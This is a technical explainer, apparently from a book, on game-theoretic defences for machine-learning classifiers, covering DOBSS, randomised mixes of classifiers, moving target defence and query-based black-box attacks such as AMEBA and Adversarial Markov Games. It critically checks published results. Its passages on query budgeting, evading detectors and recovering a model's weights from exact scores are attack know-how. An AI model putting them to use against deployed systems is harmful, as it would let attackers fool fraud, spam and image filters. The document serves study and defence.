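A bank with two defences and one kind of fraudster can calculate the best probability of using each defence with a few lines of algebra, but it needs a computer when there are six classifiers, five attacks and several types of attacker. The basic tool is linear programming, which finds the values that maximise a weighted sum while satisfying a list of inequalities between other weighted sums. Ordinary software solves such problems with thousands of unknowns in seconds.

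### One program for each attack

Suppose the defender faces a single type of attacker, who sees the defender's probabilities before choosing an attack. Let $x_i$ be the probability of running classifier $i$, and let $R_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ be the payoffs of the defender and the attacker when classifier $i$ meets attack $j$. The defender picks an attack $j$ and looks for the probabilities that do best if the attacker uses it:

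$$\max_x \sum_i x_i R_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i C_{ij} \ge \sum_i x_i C_{ik} \text{ for every attack } k, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0$$

The first condition ensures that no other attack earns the attacker more than attack $j$, so he would use it. The defender solves one such program for each attack and keeps the best result.

The earlier fraudster, for whom attack 2 means extra work, is willing to use attack 1 as long as the bank runs defence A with a probability $x$ of at most 7/12. Defence A works better against attack 1, so the program for attack 1 sets $x$ to 7/12, which catches 67.5%. The program for attack 2 requires $x$ to be at least 7/12 and gives a catch rate of at most 52.5%, so the bank uses the solution for attack 1.

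In a zero-sum game, the defender can compute its strategy with a single linear program, which maximizes $v$ subject to $v \le \sum_i x_i R_{ij}$ for every attack $j$. The solution is the minimax strategy, and $v$ is the payoff it guarantees.

### Several types and 625 programs

With several types, the defender still commits to one set of probabilities, but each type responds in his own way. The defender therefore has to specify a response for every type before solving a program. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 60% chance that attack 2 takes the fraudster extra work. If it takes no extra work, he is willing to use attack 1 only while $x$ is at most 1/3. There are four combinations of responses:

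| Fraudster with extra work | Fraudster without | Values of $x$ that fit | Best average catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack 1 | Attack 1 | Up to 1/3 | 60% |
| Attack 1 | Attack 2 | 1/3 to 7/12 | 61.5% |
| Attack 2 | Attack 1 | None | – |
| Attack 2 | Attack 2 | 7/12 and above | 52.5% |

The second row is the best, so the bank should run A with a probability just under 7/12.

With five attacks and four types, there are $5^4 = 625$ combinations and as many linear programs, which a computer can still solve easily. With ten types there are almost ten million, and with twenty there are about 95 trillion. Using Harsanyi's chance move to turn the game into a single table doesn't avoid the problem, because the table needs a column for every combination of responses.

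### DOBSS

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) puts all the combinations into one program, called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). It was designed for problems such as patrolling, where a guard doesn't know what kind of robber is watching. At the time, Los Angeles International Airport was testing a security scheduling system built around DOBSS.

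Let $p^l$ be the prior probability of attacker type $l$, and let $q^l_j$ be 1 if that type uses attack $j$ and 0 if he doesn't. DOBSS maximizes the defender's average payoff,

$$\max_{x,q,a} \sum_l \sum_i \sum_j p^l R^l_{ij}\, x_i\, q^l_j$$

subject to

$$\sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad \sum_j q^l_j = 1, \qquad 0 \le a^l - \sum_i C^l_{ij} x_i \le (1 - q^l_j) M$$

with every $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The last condition makes each type choose a best response. Its left half says that no attack earns type $l$ more than $a^l$. For the attack he uses, $q^l_j$ is 1, the right-hand side is 0, and the attack must earn exactly $a^l$. For the other attacks, the right-hand side is the large constant $M$, so the condition allows them to earn less. The program can ignore mixtures of attacks, since none earns more than the best attack in it. If several attacks tie, the program picks the one that suits the defender,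 as in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The objective multiplies $x_i$ by $q^l_j$, so it isn't linear yet. The remedy is to replace each product with a new variable $z^l_{ij}$ that can't be negative. It is enough to require

$$\sum_j z^l_{ij} = x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i z^l_{ij} = q^l_j$$

If type $l$ uses attack 3, $q^l_j$ is 0 for the other four attacks, so every $z^l_{ij}$ for those attacks must also be 0. Then $z^l_{i3} = x_i$, which equals the product it replaced. This substitution gives a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

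Paruchuri and colleagues prove that DOBSS gives the same optimum as the table with a column for every combination. The combinations don't need to be written out because the defender's payoff in that table is the sum of its payoffs against each type, weighted by the prior. For four types and five attacks, DOBSS has 20 yes-or-no variables instead of 625 columns. A solver typically starts by letting these variables take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the payoff of a group of combinations. If that limit is below the payoff of a solution it has already found, the solver discards the group.

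### Where the difficulty comes from

The solver may be unable to discard many groups. Paruchuri and colleagues cite a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that finding the leader's best commitment in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard. No known method solves every such game in time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is easy with one type, but with many, a small change in the defender's probabilities can make one type's response better for the defender and another's worse, and there may be no quick way to find the best compromise.

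The proof concerns the general problem, and many games between a classifier and its attackers are much easier. If every type's gain is the defender's loss, one linear program covers all the types:

$$\max_{x,v} \sum_l p^l v^l \quad\text{subject to}\quad v^l \le \sum_i x_i R^l_{ij} \text{ for every type } l \text{ and attack } j$$

Here $v^l$ is the payoff that the defender can guarantee against type $l$. Twenty types with five attacks each need only 100 of these inequalities. The defender can also subtract losses that depend only on its own choice, such as those from false alarms, without making the program harder to solve.

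Games with two classifiers are also easy to solve, whatever the attackers want. The defender chooses only $x$, the probability of using the first classifier. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, an attacker with five possible attacks changes his best response at most four times, so four types of attacker have at most 16 switching points in total. The defender's payoff is linear in $x$ between switching points, so the defender only needs to check those points, along with 0 and 1.

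### Nested games

DOBSS finds the best probabilities for a given list of classifiers. Zhou and Kantarcioglu's 2016 game against aggressive and mild adversaries produces the list as well as the probabilities. According to Zhou and colleagues, the learner first solves a separate Stackelberg game against each type of adversary to get a classifier suited to that type. These classifiers are then the learner's moves in a Bayesian Stackelberg game, whose solution is the probability of running each one.

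The types also differ in whether they alter only malicious inputs or harmless ones as well. Zhou and Kantarcioglu assume that the adversaries don't influence one another's decisions, so the computation involves one of the smaller games for each type, regardless of the number of adversaries.

In each of these games, the learner has to decide how strong an attack to assume. In earlier work with support vector machines, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and others found that a classifier trained to expect unlimited changes to the data did badly when the real attacks were mild. A classifier trained to expect restrained attacks performed well overall, however severe the real ones were.

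Building one classifier per attack type can also leave out the most useful classifier. One trained against all the types together may be second best against each type and still better than any mix of specialists, as was the network retrained on both kinds of image in the earlier CAPTCHA example. Adding such a classifier to the list requires one more round of training and adds one more unknown to the program.

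### A mix of original and retrained networks

Quadri (2024), in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, tested games of this kind on four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error and keeps the total change within a limit. One game had a weak attacker and a strong one, with the strength parameter $k$ set to 1 and 3, and another used 5 and 7. The defender could run the original network, run a version retrained on attacked images, or mix the two.

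These are the published percentages for VGG13, one of the four networks. The original scored 94.24% on clean images.

| Attack strength $k$ | Original, on attacked images | Retrained, on clean images | Mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.41 | 17.93 | 38.05–43.81 |
| 3 | 14.38 | 16.97 | same game as $k = 1$ |
| 5 | 25.17 | 15.66 | 35.96–37.59 |
| 7 | 10.24 | 17.58 | same game as $k = 5$ |

Quadri concludes that the mix is the best solution when the defender doesn't know which adversary it will face, because the mix is more accurate than the original network under the strongest attack and more accurate than the retrained network on clean images. Both comparisons are easy to win, since random guessing would score 10%. Under the weakest attack, the original VGG13 scored almost 10 percentage points above the mix's highest score. The other three original networks also scored higher than their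 mixes under that attack.

It isn't clear whether the mix's accuracy refers to attacked images or to a combination of attacked and clean ones, but always running a single network would have done better either way. On attacked images, the retrained VGG13 would have beaten the mix, with scores of 63% and about 47% in the game with the weaker pair of attacks. If clean and attacked images count equally, the original network would have beaten it, averaging 74% under the weakest attack and 52% under the strongest. An optimal mix can't do worse than a single network, because the program can choose to run one network all the time.

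The payoffs may explain part of this. Each attacker chooses between a "selective" strategy, whose payoff is the error rate on attacked images, and a "universal" one, whose payoff is the sum of that and the error rate on clean images. Both strategies appear to use the same altered images, and an error rate can't be negative, so the universal payoff is always at least as high. The attacker therefore never has a reason to choose the selective strategy. The defender's average payoff is then linear in $x$, so running one of the two networks all the time is optimal.

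The text and the tables also disagree about the attack strengths. Quadri writes that accuracy falls as $k$ rises, but in the tables all four original networks do about 11 points better at $k = 5$ than at $k = 3$. The text gives the figures 25.17 and 15.66 for $k = 3$ and 16.97 for $k = 5$, while the tables reverse the labels. Swapping the two labels in the tables would make accuracy fall steadily from 53% to 10%, so the games probably used strengths 1 and 5, and 3 and 7. Quadri also describes the retrained network's figures of 16% to 18% as its accuracy after an attack in one passage and as its accuracy on clean images in others.

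If the figures do refer to clean images, the retraining went badly wrong, since the defended CIFAR-10 models in Fenaux and colleagues' study classified about 88% of clean images correctly. We could learn little about mixing in general from a mix with such a poor network. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Training for Machine Learning Classifiers Against Multiple Adversaries*, Quadri (2025) calls the nested game a "scalable foundation" for robust training, but two networks and two types of attacker are too few to test that claim.

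### Learning the mix by self-play

In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick used simulated play instead of a linear program. Their classifiers were three versions of a neural network that reads reviews on the website Yelp character by character and labels them positive or negative. They trained L0 on clean reviews, then hardened L1 with 200,000 reviews in which an attacker had replaced one character, and L2 with the same number in which he had replaced two. The attacker's type is the number of replaced characters, from none to three. These are the percentages of reviews that each version labelled correctly:

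| | L0 | L1 | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 93.92 | 94.26 | 94.00 |
| Strength 1 | 86.84 | 88.00 | 87.82 |
| Strength 2 | 77.06 | 79.22 | 81.52 |
| Strength 3 | 68.14 | 70.56 | 75.02 |

L0 is the least accurate in every row, so without costs a defender should not use it under any prior. The choice between L1 and L2 depends on the prior. L1 is 0.26 points better on clean reviews, and L2 is 2.30 points better at strength 2. If these are the only two possibilities, L2 is the better choice when the probability of an attack is above 0.26/(0.26 + 2.30), or about 10%. If the attacks have strength 3 instead, the threshold is about 5.5%.

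The learner finds its strategy by playing against a simulated adversary:

1. The learner chooses a classifier and the adversary chooses a strength.
2. The adversary sends ten reviews altered to that strength, and both players receive payoffs, which include the cost of using the classifier.
3. They continue until they have made 20 moves, following one path through the game tree.
4. The program passes the payoffs back up the path, so that moves with good results get higher scores.
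5. The learner updates its belief about how common each strength is and starts another trial.

This procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths through a tree too large to search completely. With three classifiers and four strengths, a tree of 20 moves has $12^{10}$ (about 62 billion) endings, and the experiment used ten trials.

A search like this has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. One of the two rules in the study, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each move's estimated payoff:

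$$\text{score} = \text{estimated payoff} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits to the position and $n$ is the number of times the move has been tried there. The study set $C$ to 2. After 100 visits, a classifier tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.86, and one tried five times gets 2.71. If a correct label is worth about 1 point, these bonuses are far larger than the differences in accuracy between the classifiers. The other rule, which the study calls Bayes Nash equilibrium (BNE), picks a best response to the current beliefs.

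The learner updates its beliefs either by counting how often each attack strength followed each classifier, a method called fictitious play, or by applying Bayes' rule to similar counts. Both methods brought the belief to within about 5% of the true distribution after roughly six trials. The counts are available because the game is simulated and the program knows the strength of every attack, whereas a defender receiving real reviews would have to infer it.

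The experiments then tested four mixtures of reviews, in each of which 98% of the reviews had the same strength. The table compares the resulting accuracies with those of L2 alone.

| | Self-play, UCB | Self-play, BNE | L2 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 93.21 | 93.02 | 94.00 |
| Strength 1 | 87.16 | 86.70 | 87.82 |
| Strength 2 | 80.62 | 80.80 | 81.52 |
| Strength 3 | 72.22 | 70.90 | 75.02 |

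Dasgupta and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable to L2's and not degraded. In the first three rows, the loss is about 1 point or less, and some of it may be noise. On clean reviews, for example, self-play scored lower than any of the three classifiers did alone, even allowing for the 2% of other reviews. At strength 3, the loss is 2.8 points with UCB and 4.1 with BNE, which is about what the mix of classifiers would produce. Both rules used L2 for less than 40% of these reviews, and the accuracies of the separate classifiers imply an average of about 71.4%.

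With BNE, self-play matches each attack strength to the classifier hardened against it. They also say this of self-play in general, but with UCB the learner used L1 for only 24% of the strength-1 reviews, less often than L0 or L2.

The case for self-play therefore depends on costs. Dasgupta and colleagues report that self-play gave the learner a higher payoff than L2 alone because L0 and L1 cost less to use, but they don't give the costs. If a correct label is worth 1 point, L0 has to cost at least 0.069 points less per review than L2 to be worth using at strength 3. On clean reviews, the difference only has to be 0.0008 points. The cost they mean is mainly that of hardening a classifier, including collecting altered reviews and training on them. A defender who has trained all three versions has already incurred that cost, and each should cost about the same to run because all three are copies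 of the same network with different settings.

This game also doesn't need tree search, because the choice of classifier in one round doesn't change any classifier's accuracy in the next. The defender can solve a single round from the table. In the tests, the mixture of attack strengths stayed the same whatever the defender did. Against an opponent who doesn't react, some single classifier is always at least as good as any mix of classifiers.

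### A moving target on small devices

Mixing classifiers helps more when each has a different weakness. *EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020) presents a "moving target defence", which keeps changing the model that an attacker has to fool. It is designed to protect image classifiers on small devices such as smart cameras, which can't run the large networks that resist attacks best.

Qian and colleagues first used adversarial training on a large network, ResNet-101, in a simulated data centre. They then trained six small networks to imitate its outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. Because the small networks might all learn the same weaknesses, they calculated, for each image, the direction of change that would most increase each network's error, and penalized networks whose directions were alike. When a user submits an image, a scheduling computer sends it to one of the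 six networks, chosen at random with probabilities from a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

The game has two types of user. A legitimate user can only send a clean image. An attacker builds an adversarial example on one of five substitute models and sends it. The prior is the share of images that come from attackers. Qian and colleagues tested this game on ImageNet, using six Raspberry Pi computers as the small devices. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks built on three of the substitutes.

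| Network | Clean | MobileNet substitute | ShuffleNet substitute | SqueezeNet substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2-1.0 | 68.93 | 25.92 | 53.43 | 51.66 |
| MobileNetV2-0.75 | 67.88 | 30.06 | 50.74 | 48.72 |
| ShuffleNetV2-0.5 | 64.98 | 52.77 | 27.16 | 50.62 |
| ShuffleNetV2-1.0 | 66.37 | 50.22 | 18.62 | 54.02 |
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 61.98 | 40.54 | 42.19 | 28.81 |
| SqueezeNet-1.1 | 63.45 | 41.31 | 45.20 | 31.13 |

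Each network is weakest against a substitute from its own family. If every image is an attack, the best single choice is SqueezeNet-1.1, which guarantees 31.1%. The solution to the zero-sum linear program uses MobileNetV2-0.75 for 27% of images, ShuffleNetV2-0.5 for 29% and SqueezeNet-1.1 for 44%. This guarantees 41.5%, including against the two substitutes left out of the table. The attacker can hold the defender to that figure by using the MobileNet and ShuffleNet substitutes about 43% of the time each and the SqueezeNet one otherwise.

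Qian and colleagues report a mix of all six networks, with probabilities between 9% and 31%. Against the PGD figures, it guarantees about 40.6%, slightly less than the optimum. They solved the game with DOBSS because the general problem is NP-hard, but their own game isn't. Only the attacker has a choice, and the attacker's success rate equals the defender's error rate, so a single linear program solves the game for any prior.

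Their headline result is a gain of about 43% in accuracy against M-DI²-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer well between models. This gain seems to be relative, since the mix scored 41.09% under that attack and MobileNetV2-1.0 scored 28.74%, a difference of about 12 percentage points, or 43% of the lower score.

They also claim that the mix is about 15% more accurate than any single network whatever the share of attacks. This can't be right when there are no attacks, because the scheduler then always uses MobileNetV2-1.0. According to the PGD figures, a mix starts to help only when attackers send more than about 9.5% of the images. At 10%, the best mix is less than a tenth of a point better than MobileNetV2-1.0 alone.

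Penalizing similarity between the classifiers had a larger effect than the 10-point gain from mixing shown in the table. Under PGD attacks, the accuracy of the whole system rose from 27.34% without the penalty to 55.68% with the penalty at its highest setting. A defender with several similar classifiers may therefore gain more from making them differ than from calculating the probabilities more precisely.

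### Which method for which game

| Game | Method |
| --- | --- |
| One type, zero-sum | One linear program |
| One type with payoffs of his own | One linear program per attack |
| Several types, each zero-sum against the defender | One linear program with a guaranteed payoff for each type |
| Two classifiers, any payoffs | Check each probability where some type switches attacks |
| Up to a few thousand combinations of responses | One linear program per combination |
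| More combinations than that | DOBSS or a later mixed-integer solver |
| Too many possible classifiers to list | Roussillon and Loiseau's flagging probabilities, if their payoffs fit |
| Early moves change what the players can do or know later | Tree search |

Before using the slower methods, the defender should check whether the game can be made smaller. The defender can remove a classifier like L0, which is worse than another against every attack, unless it is cheaper or changes how an attacker responds. An attacker type with only one possible attack does not increase the number of combinations, because its response is already known.

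With DOBSS, the defender also knows the most it could lose by stopping early, which tree search usually can't provide. The mixed-integer solver keeps an upper limit on the best possible payoff, so if its best solution so far catches 61% of attacks and the limit is 62%, stopping loses at most 1 percentage point. With tree search, the defender can at least compare its result with the best single classifier, which can be found from a payoff table alone.

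## Modelling attackers who cannot see inside the classifier

The attackers against Qian and colleagues' six small networks built their images using substitute models and never queried the networks themselves. An attacker who can send queries has more decisions to make, and the defender must decide how much the classifier's answers should reveal.

### What the attacker sees and what it costs him

| The attacker sees | What he decides | What a query costs him | How the game changes |
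| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Which altered input to send, using only a surrogate | He makes no queries before attacking | The two sides in effect choose at the same time |
| Labels only | What to ask, and when to stop asking and attack | A fee, some time and some risk of discovery | Each answer takes him to a new information set |
| Scores | The same, with more to go on after each answer | The same per query, but he usually needs fewer | The defender can also choose how precise its answers are |

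A score is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. Suppose a filter rates a spam email as 93% likely to be spam, and the rating falls to 88% when the spammer changes one word. If he sees the scores, he knows that the change helped. If he sees only labels, he sees "spam" both times and learns much less until a change alters the label. The one-pixel attack in the CAPTCHA study relied on scores in this way.

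An attacker who sees exact scores can completely reconstruct a simple classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A filter that does this with 54 words has 54 weights and a constant. Each exact probability gives the attacker one equation in these 55 unknowns, so 55 suitable answers determine the whole filter. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) lists this among the known ways answers leak a model.

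Queries often cost money. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) gives the example of commercial prediction services that charge for access, and adds that an intrusion detection system may limit how many queries an attacker can make before his opportunity ends. An attacker can weaken per-account limits by opening several accounts. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, which attributed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three competing laboratories using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 exchanges per account. The laboratories were copying a language model's abilities, not evading a classifier, but an evader could spread his queries in the same way.

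### Fooling classifiers he never queries

An attacker who sees nothing must choose an attack without knowing which classifier it will meet, just as the defender must choose a classifier without knowing which attack it will face. The fraudster in the earlier example, who used each attack half the time, could count on getting 40% of his cheques through without testing the bank's software.

Bose, Gidel and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Games*, applied this idea in 2020 to whole families of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture, or arrangement of layers. The attacker knows the family and has data similar to the target's training data. He then plays both sides of a game on his own computer. One player is a generator, a network that alters images. The other is a representative classifier from the family, which learns to label the altered images correctly. The objective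 is

$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\text{loss}\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\text{loss}(f(x),\,y)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $\mathcal F$ the family and $f$ the representative classifier. The alteration may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. The random number $z$ lets the generator alter the same image in different ways, which makes its strategy a mixed one. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures errors on ordinary images. It keeps the representative classifier realistic, because a real target also has to label ordinary images well. The attacks worked best when $\lambda$ was above zero.

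Apart from this term, the formula is the same as for adversarial training but with the order reversed, so the generator commits first and the classifier responds. Bose and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the order makes no difference and the game has an equilibrium. With $\lambda = 0$, the generator's equilibrium strategy then guarantees a minimum average loss against every classifier in the family.

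The main conditions are that the generator can use any alteration within the limit and that the family is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two classifiers in the family is also in it. Linear classifiers and the family of all possible classifiers meet the second condition, but networks with a fixed architecture don't. Bose and colleagues argue that neural networks are still good candidates for approximating the equilibrium because they can closely match almost any function, but there is no proof in their work that training will reach it.

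The best attack on a linear classifier shifts every example of a class by the same amount toward the other class. This brings the averages of the two classes closer together, and linear classifiers depend mostly on those averages.

The attacker's guarantee can be weak. A larger family of classifiers gives the classifier player more options, so an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can never guarantee more than one who does. If the family contains a classifier that no permitted alteration can fool, the attacker can guarantee almost nothing.

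In the main experiment, the attacker knew the training data of a set of CIFAR-10 classifiers but not their architecture. He prepared his attack with a classifier of one architecture, then used it on classifiers of five architectures, whose normal error rates were between 7% and 13%. These are the average error rates under attack:

| Attacker's own classifier | Best earlier attack | Trained generator |
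| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2% | 92.4% |
| VGG-16 | 62.7% | 92.5% |

Which classifier the attacker started with greatly affected the earlier attack but hardly affected the generator. Bose and colleagues report an average gain of 29.9% relative to the earlier attack's error rates, while the gain in the table averages about 21 percentage points. The gain was much smaller when the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training images. The generator then succeeded 87.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 84.0% for the best earlier attack, and the two tied on MNIST.

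These error rates are for ordinary members of the family and provide little information about the guarantee, which must hold for every member. Against a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which also belongs to the family, the generator raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The error rate it can guarantee against every member is therefore at most 21.6%. The attacker had used his own undefended classifier as a surrogate for the target, and Fenaux and colleagues have since found that a defended surrogate works better against defended targets.

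### Improve the surrogate or attack?

An attacker with a limited number of queries can use each one to improve his surrogate or to try an attack. Suppose he has 100 queries, and attacks built on his surrogate initially fool the real classifier 30% of the time. Each query used for training raises that rate by 1 percentage point, up to 80%. If he trains first and then attacks, $n$ training queries give him $(100-n)(0.30+0.01n)$ successes on average, as long as $n$ is at most 50.

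| Training queries | Attacks | Success rate | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 20 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 35 | 65 | 65% | 42.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 70 | 30 | 80% | 24 |

Each additional training query leaves the attacker one fewer attack but makes every remaining attack 1 percentage point more likely to succeed. The two effects balance after 35 training queries, when he has 65 attacks left that each succeed 65% of the time. To choose the right number of training queries, he has to know how fast the surrogate improves. If the success rate never rises above 40%, he should stop training after 10 queries and expect 36 successes, since training for 35 would give him only 26.

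If the attacker in the same example is limited to 30 queries, he should not train, and he gets 9 successes. The limit removes 70% of his queries and 79% of his successes. Charging for queries also helps the defender. If a success is worth £10 to the attacker and a query costs £4, he makes £22.50 with 100 queries but would lose money with 30, so he does not attack.

Calzavara and colleagues treat the choice between training and attacking as a multi-armed bandit problem. In each of $T$ rounds, the player picks one of two or more actions, each with an unknown probability of success, and sees only whether that action succeeded. To get as many successes as possible, the player must balance actions that have worked well against those it has rarely tried, as in tree search.

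AMEBA handles this with Thompson sampling. It counts each action's successes and failures, starting both counts at 1, and draws a random number for each action from a beta distribution determined by its two counts. It then takes the action with the higher number. For example, if attacks have succeeded 6 times out of 10 and training 3 times out of 10, the draws average 58% for attacks and 33% for training. AMEBA would then train in about one round in ten. As evidence builds up, it tries the worse action less often.

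An attack counts as a success if the real classifier mislabels the input. Training counts as a success if the new answer improves the surrogate's measured accuracy at predicting the classifier's labels. As Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't quite a bandit problem, because success probabilities in a bandit problem stay fixed, while training changes the success rate of both actions. The two kinds of success also differ in value, since the attacker wants mislabelled inputs and a better surrogate helps him only if he has enough queries left to use it. The method therefore has to be tested in experiments.

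The experiments used three public data sets and three kinds of target, with a linear surrogate and a limit of 1,000 queries. They included a comparison with 15 fixed plans, which used 100 to 800 answers for training and then only attacked. The table shows the number of successes on each data set against a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The spam data are the 4,601 emails from the earlier experiment with naive Bayes.

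| | Best fixed plan | AMEBA | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam, smaller alterations | 245 | 395 | 61% |
| Spam, larger alterations | 462 | 560 | 21% |
| Wine, smaller alterations | 230 | 241 | 5% |
| Wine, larger alterations | 406 | 454 | 12% |
| CodRNA, smaller alterations | 290 | 411 | 42% |
| CodRNA, larger alterations | 475 | 560 | 18% |

An attacker wouldn't know in advance which fixed plan was best, so even matching that plan would be a good result for AMEBA. On the spam filter, AMEBA did better than the best fixed plan because it made more attacks, although a smaller share of them succeeded (78% to 84%, compared with 89% to 94%).

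Much of AMEBA's gain comes from retrying messages. If it can't find an alteration of a message that fools the surrogate, it puts the message back and may try again once the surrogate has changed. When Calzavara and colleagues removed this feature, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed plan on the spam filters built from decision trees, so choosing when to switch was not enough to explain its success on those filters.

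The comparison also somewhat favoured AMEBA. Each fixed plan took its extra training messages from the 900 it could otherwise have attacked, while AMEBA trained on a separate pool and could attack all 900. A fixed plan also never sent messages that failed to fool the surrogate, so it left those queries unused. A fairer test would give both attackers the same messages and let the fixed plan use all its queries.

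### When both sides learn

The classifier in AMEBA's experiments answers every query truthfully and never reacts to the attacker. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, let both sides react. They call their framework Adversarial Markov Games, which was also the paper's original title. A Markov game moves from one state to another, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on what the players do. Each player $i$ looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes, that maximizes

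$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma_i^{\,t}\, r_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the player's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma_i$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The full state includes everything both players know, but each player sees only part of it:

| | Attacker | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes | The labels returned, the number of queries so far and his recent progress | The content of each query and of earlier ones it judged suspicious |
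| Chooses | The settings of his attack and, in the harder games, ways to disguise his queries | How close a query must be to the last suspicious one to count as part of the attack |
| Earns rewards for | Shrinking the alteration while keeping the wrong label | Catching attack queries and answering honest ones correctly |

The attacker sees only labels. He starts with an image that already gets the label he wants and gradually makes it more like the image he wants misclassified. Honest queries are chance moves, and in the experiments each new query was equally likely to be honest or part of the attack. If the defender judges a query suspicious, it returns the second most likely label instead of the most likely one, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call misdirection.

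The defender's rewards discourage it from suspecting everyone. Let $h$ be the distance, from 0 to 1, within which the defender treats queries as suspicious. After an honest query, the defender gets $1-h$ if the answer was correct and $-1$ if it wasn't. Its reward from honest users is therefore highest when $h$ is small, but catching attacks may require a larger $h$. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, but the attacker's and defender's rewards in training were not exact opposites.

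Both players use reinforcement learning, which tries actions and makes those with better results more likely. If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary one-player problem and can learn a best response without knowing how the opponent works. When both learn at once, this method no longer guarantees that their policies will converge.

The tests used two existing label-only attacks. BAGS searches partly at random, and every query is a possible adversarial example. HSJA uses most of its queries to find which way the classifier's decision boundary runs. The table shows how many of 100 attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network succeeded within 5,000 queries.

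| | BAGS | HSJA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, attacker fixed | 5 | 100 |
| No defence, attacker learns | 100 | 100 |
| Neither side adapts | 0 | 7 |
| Only the attacker learns | 93 | 85 |
| Only the defender learns | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker learns to beat that trained defence | 30 | 2 |
| Defender then learns to beat that attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Both learn at once, best run for the attacker | 5 | 23 |
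| Both learn at once, best run for the defender | 0 | 1 |

Fixed attacks succeeded against the fixed defence 0% and 7% of the time, so a defender who tested only against them would have thought the defence nearly perfect. Attackers who learned raised these rates to 93% and 85%. BAGS also looked harmless with its standard settings, even against a network with no active defence, but it succeeded every time once the attacker could tune those settings.

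In most rows the side that learned last did well, as we should expect when each side finds a best response to a fixed opponent. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see a sign of an equilibrium in how the success rates level off over successive rounds. To confirm one, they would have to show that neither side could gain by learning again, and BAGS gained 30 points when it retrained against the first trained defence. The last two rows show each side's best runs, not averages, so they give only a rough range.

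The learned defences reduced accuracy for honest users only slightly. The network's normal accuracy was 91.7%, and it stayed above 91.3% with the defences when half of the queries were attacks. When there were no attacks, accuracy with the same defences fell to between 90.5% and 91.0%. A defender who is rarely attacked would therefore give a wrong answer to roughly one extra honest user in a hundred.

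Repeating the experiments with an adversarially trained network changed the success rates only slightly. However, the threshold for success was too generous to show what adversarial training achieved. An attack counted as successful if the total alteration was below 3, on a scale where the images started about 20 apart. With no active defence, a learning HSJA attacker reduced the average alteration to 0.39 on the ordinary network, but only to 0.73 on the adversarially trained one.

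The defender also does worse when it has trained for the wrong type of attacker. OARS, another adaptive attack, is designed to get past defences that refuse suspicious queries. Its HSJA version succeeded 50% of the time against a defence trained on a different attacker, and 5% of the time after the defence had trained against OARS. The BAGS version never succeeded against either defence.

When the defender refuses a query, the attacker learns that he has been noticed and can keep adjusting his queries until the refusals stop. Misdirection gives him an answer that looks like any other, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prefer it. However, they never ran the same defence once with refusals and once with misdirection, so their experiments don't measure the difference. They also had OARS treat every unhelpful label as a refusal, so it lacked the clear signal it was designed to use.

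Misdirection can be worse than refusal for honest users. If a bank's software refuses to read a cheque, a clerk can look at it, but if the software deliberately returns the second most likely amount, the customer may not notice the error for weeks. The defender's payoffs should penalise the two differently, because counting both as errors on clean inputs would hide this difference.

### How much should an answer reveal?

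A defender can also abstain, for example by sending a payment for manual review. Gaikwad asks which queries a classifier should abstain on if it can do so for only a fixed share of ordinary inputs. In the opening example, a fraud filter gives each payment a risk between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the risk is below a secret threshold. The filter may abstain on 30% of payments, either at random or by choosing those closest to the threshold. If risks are spread evenly, the second rule covers payments within 0.15 of the threshold on either side.

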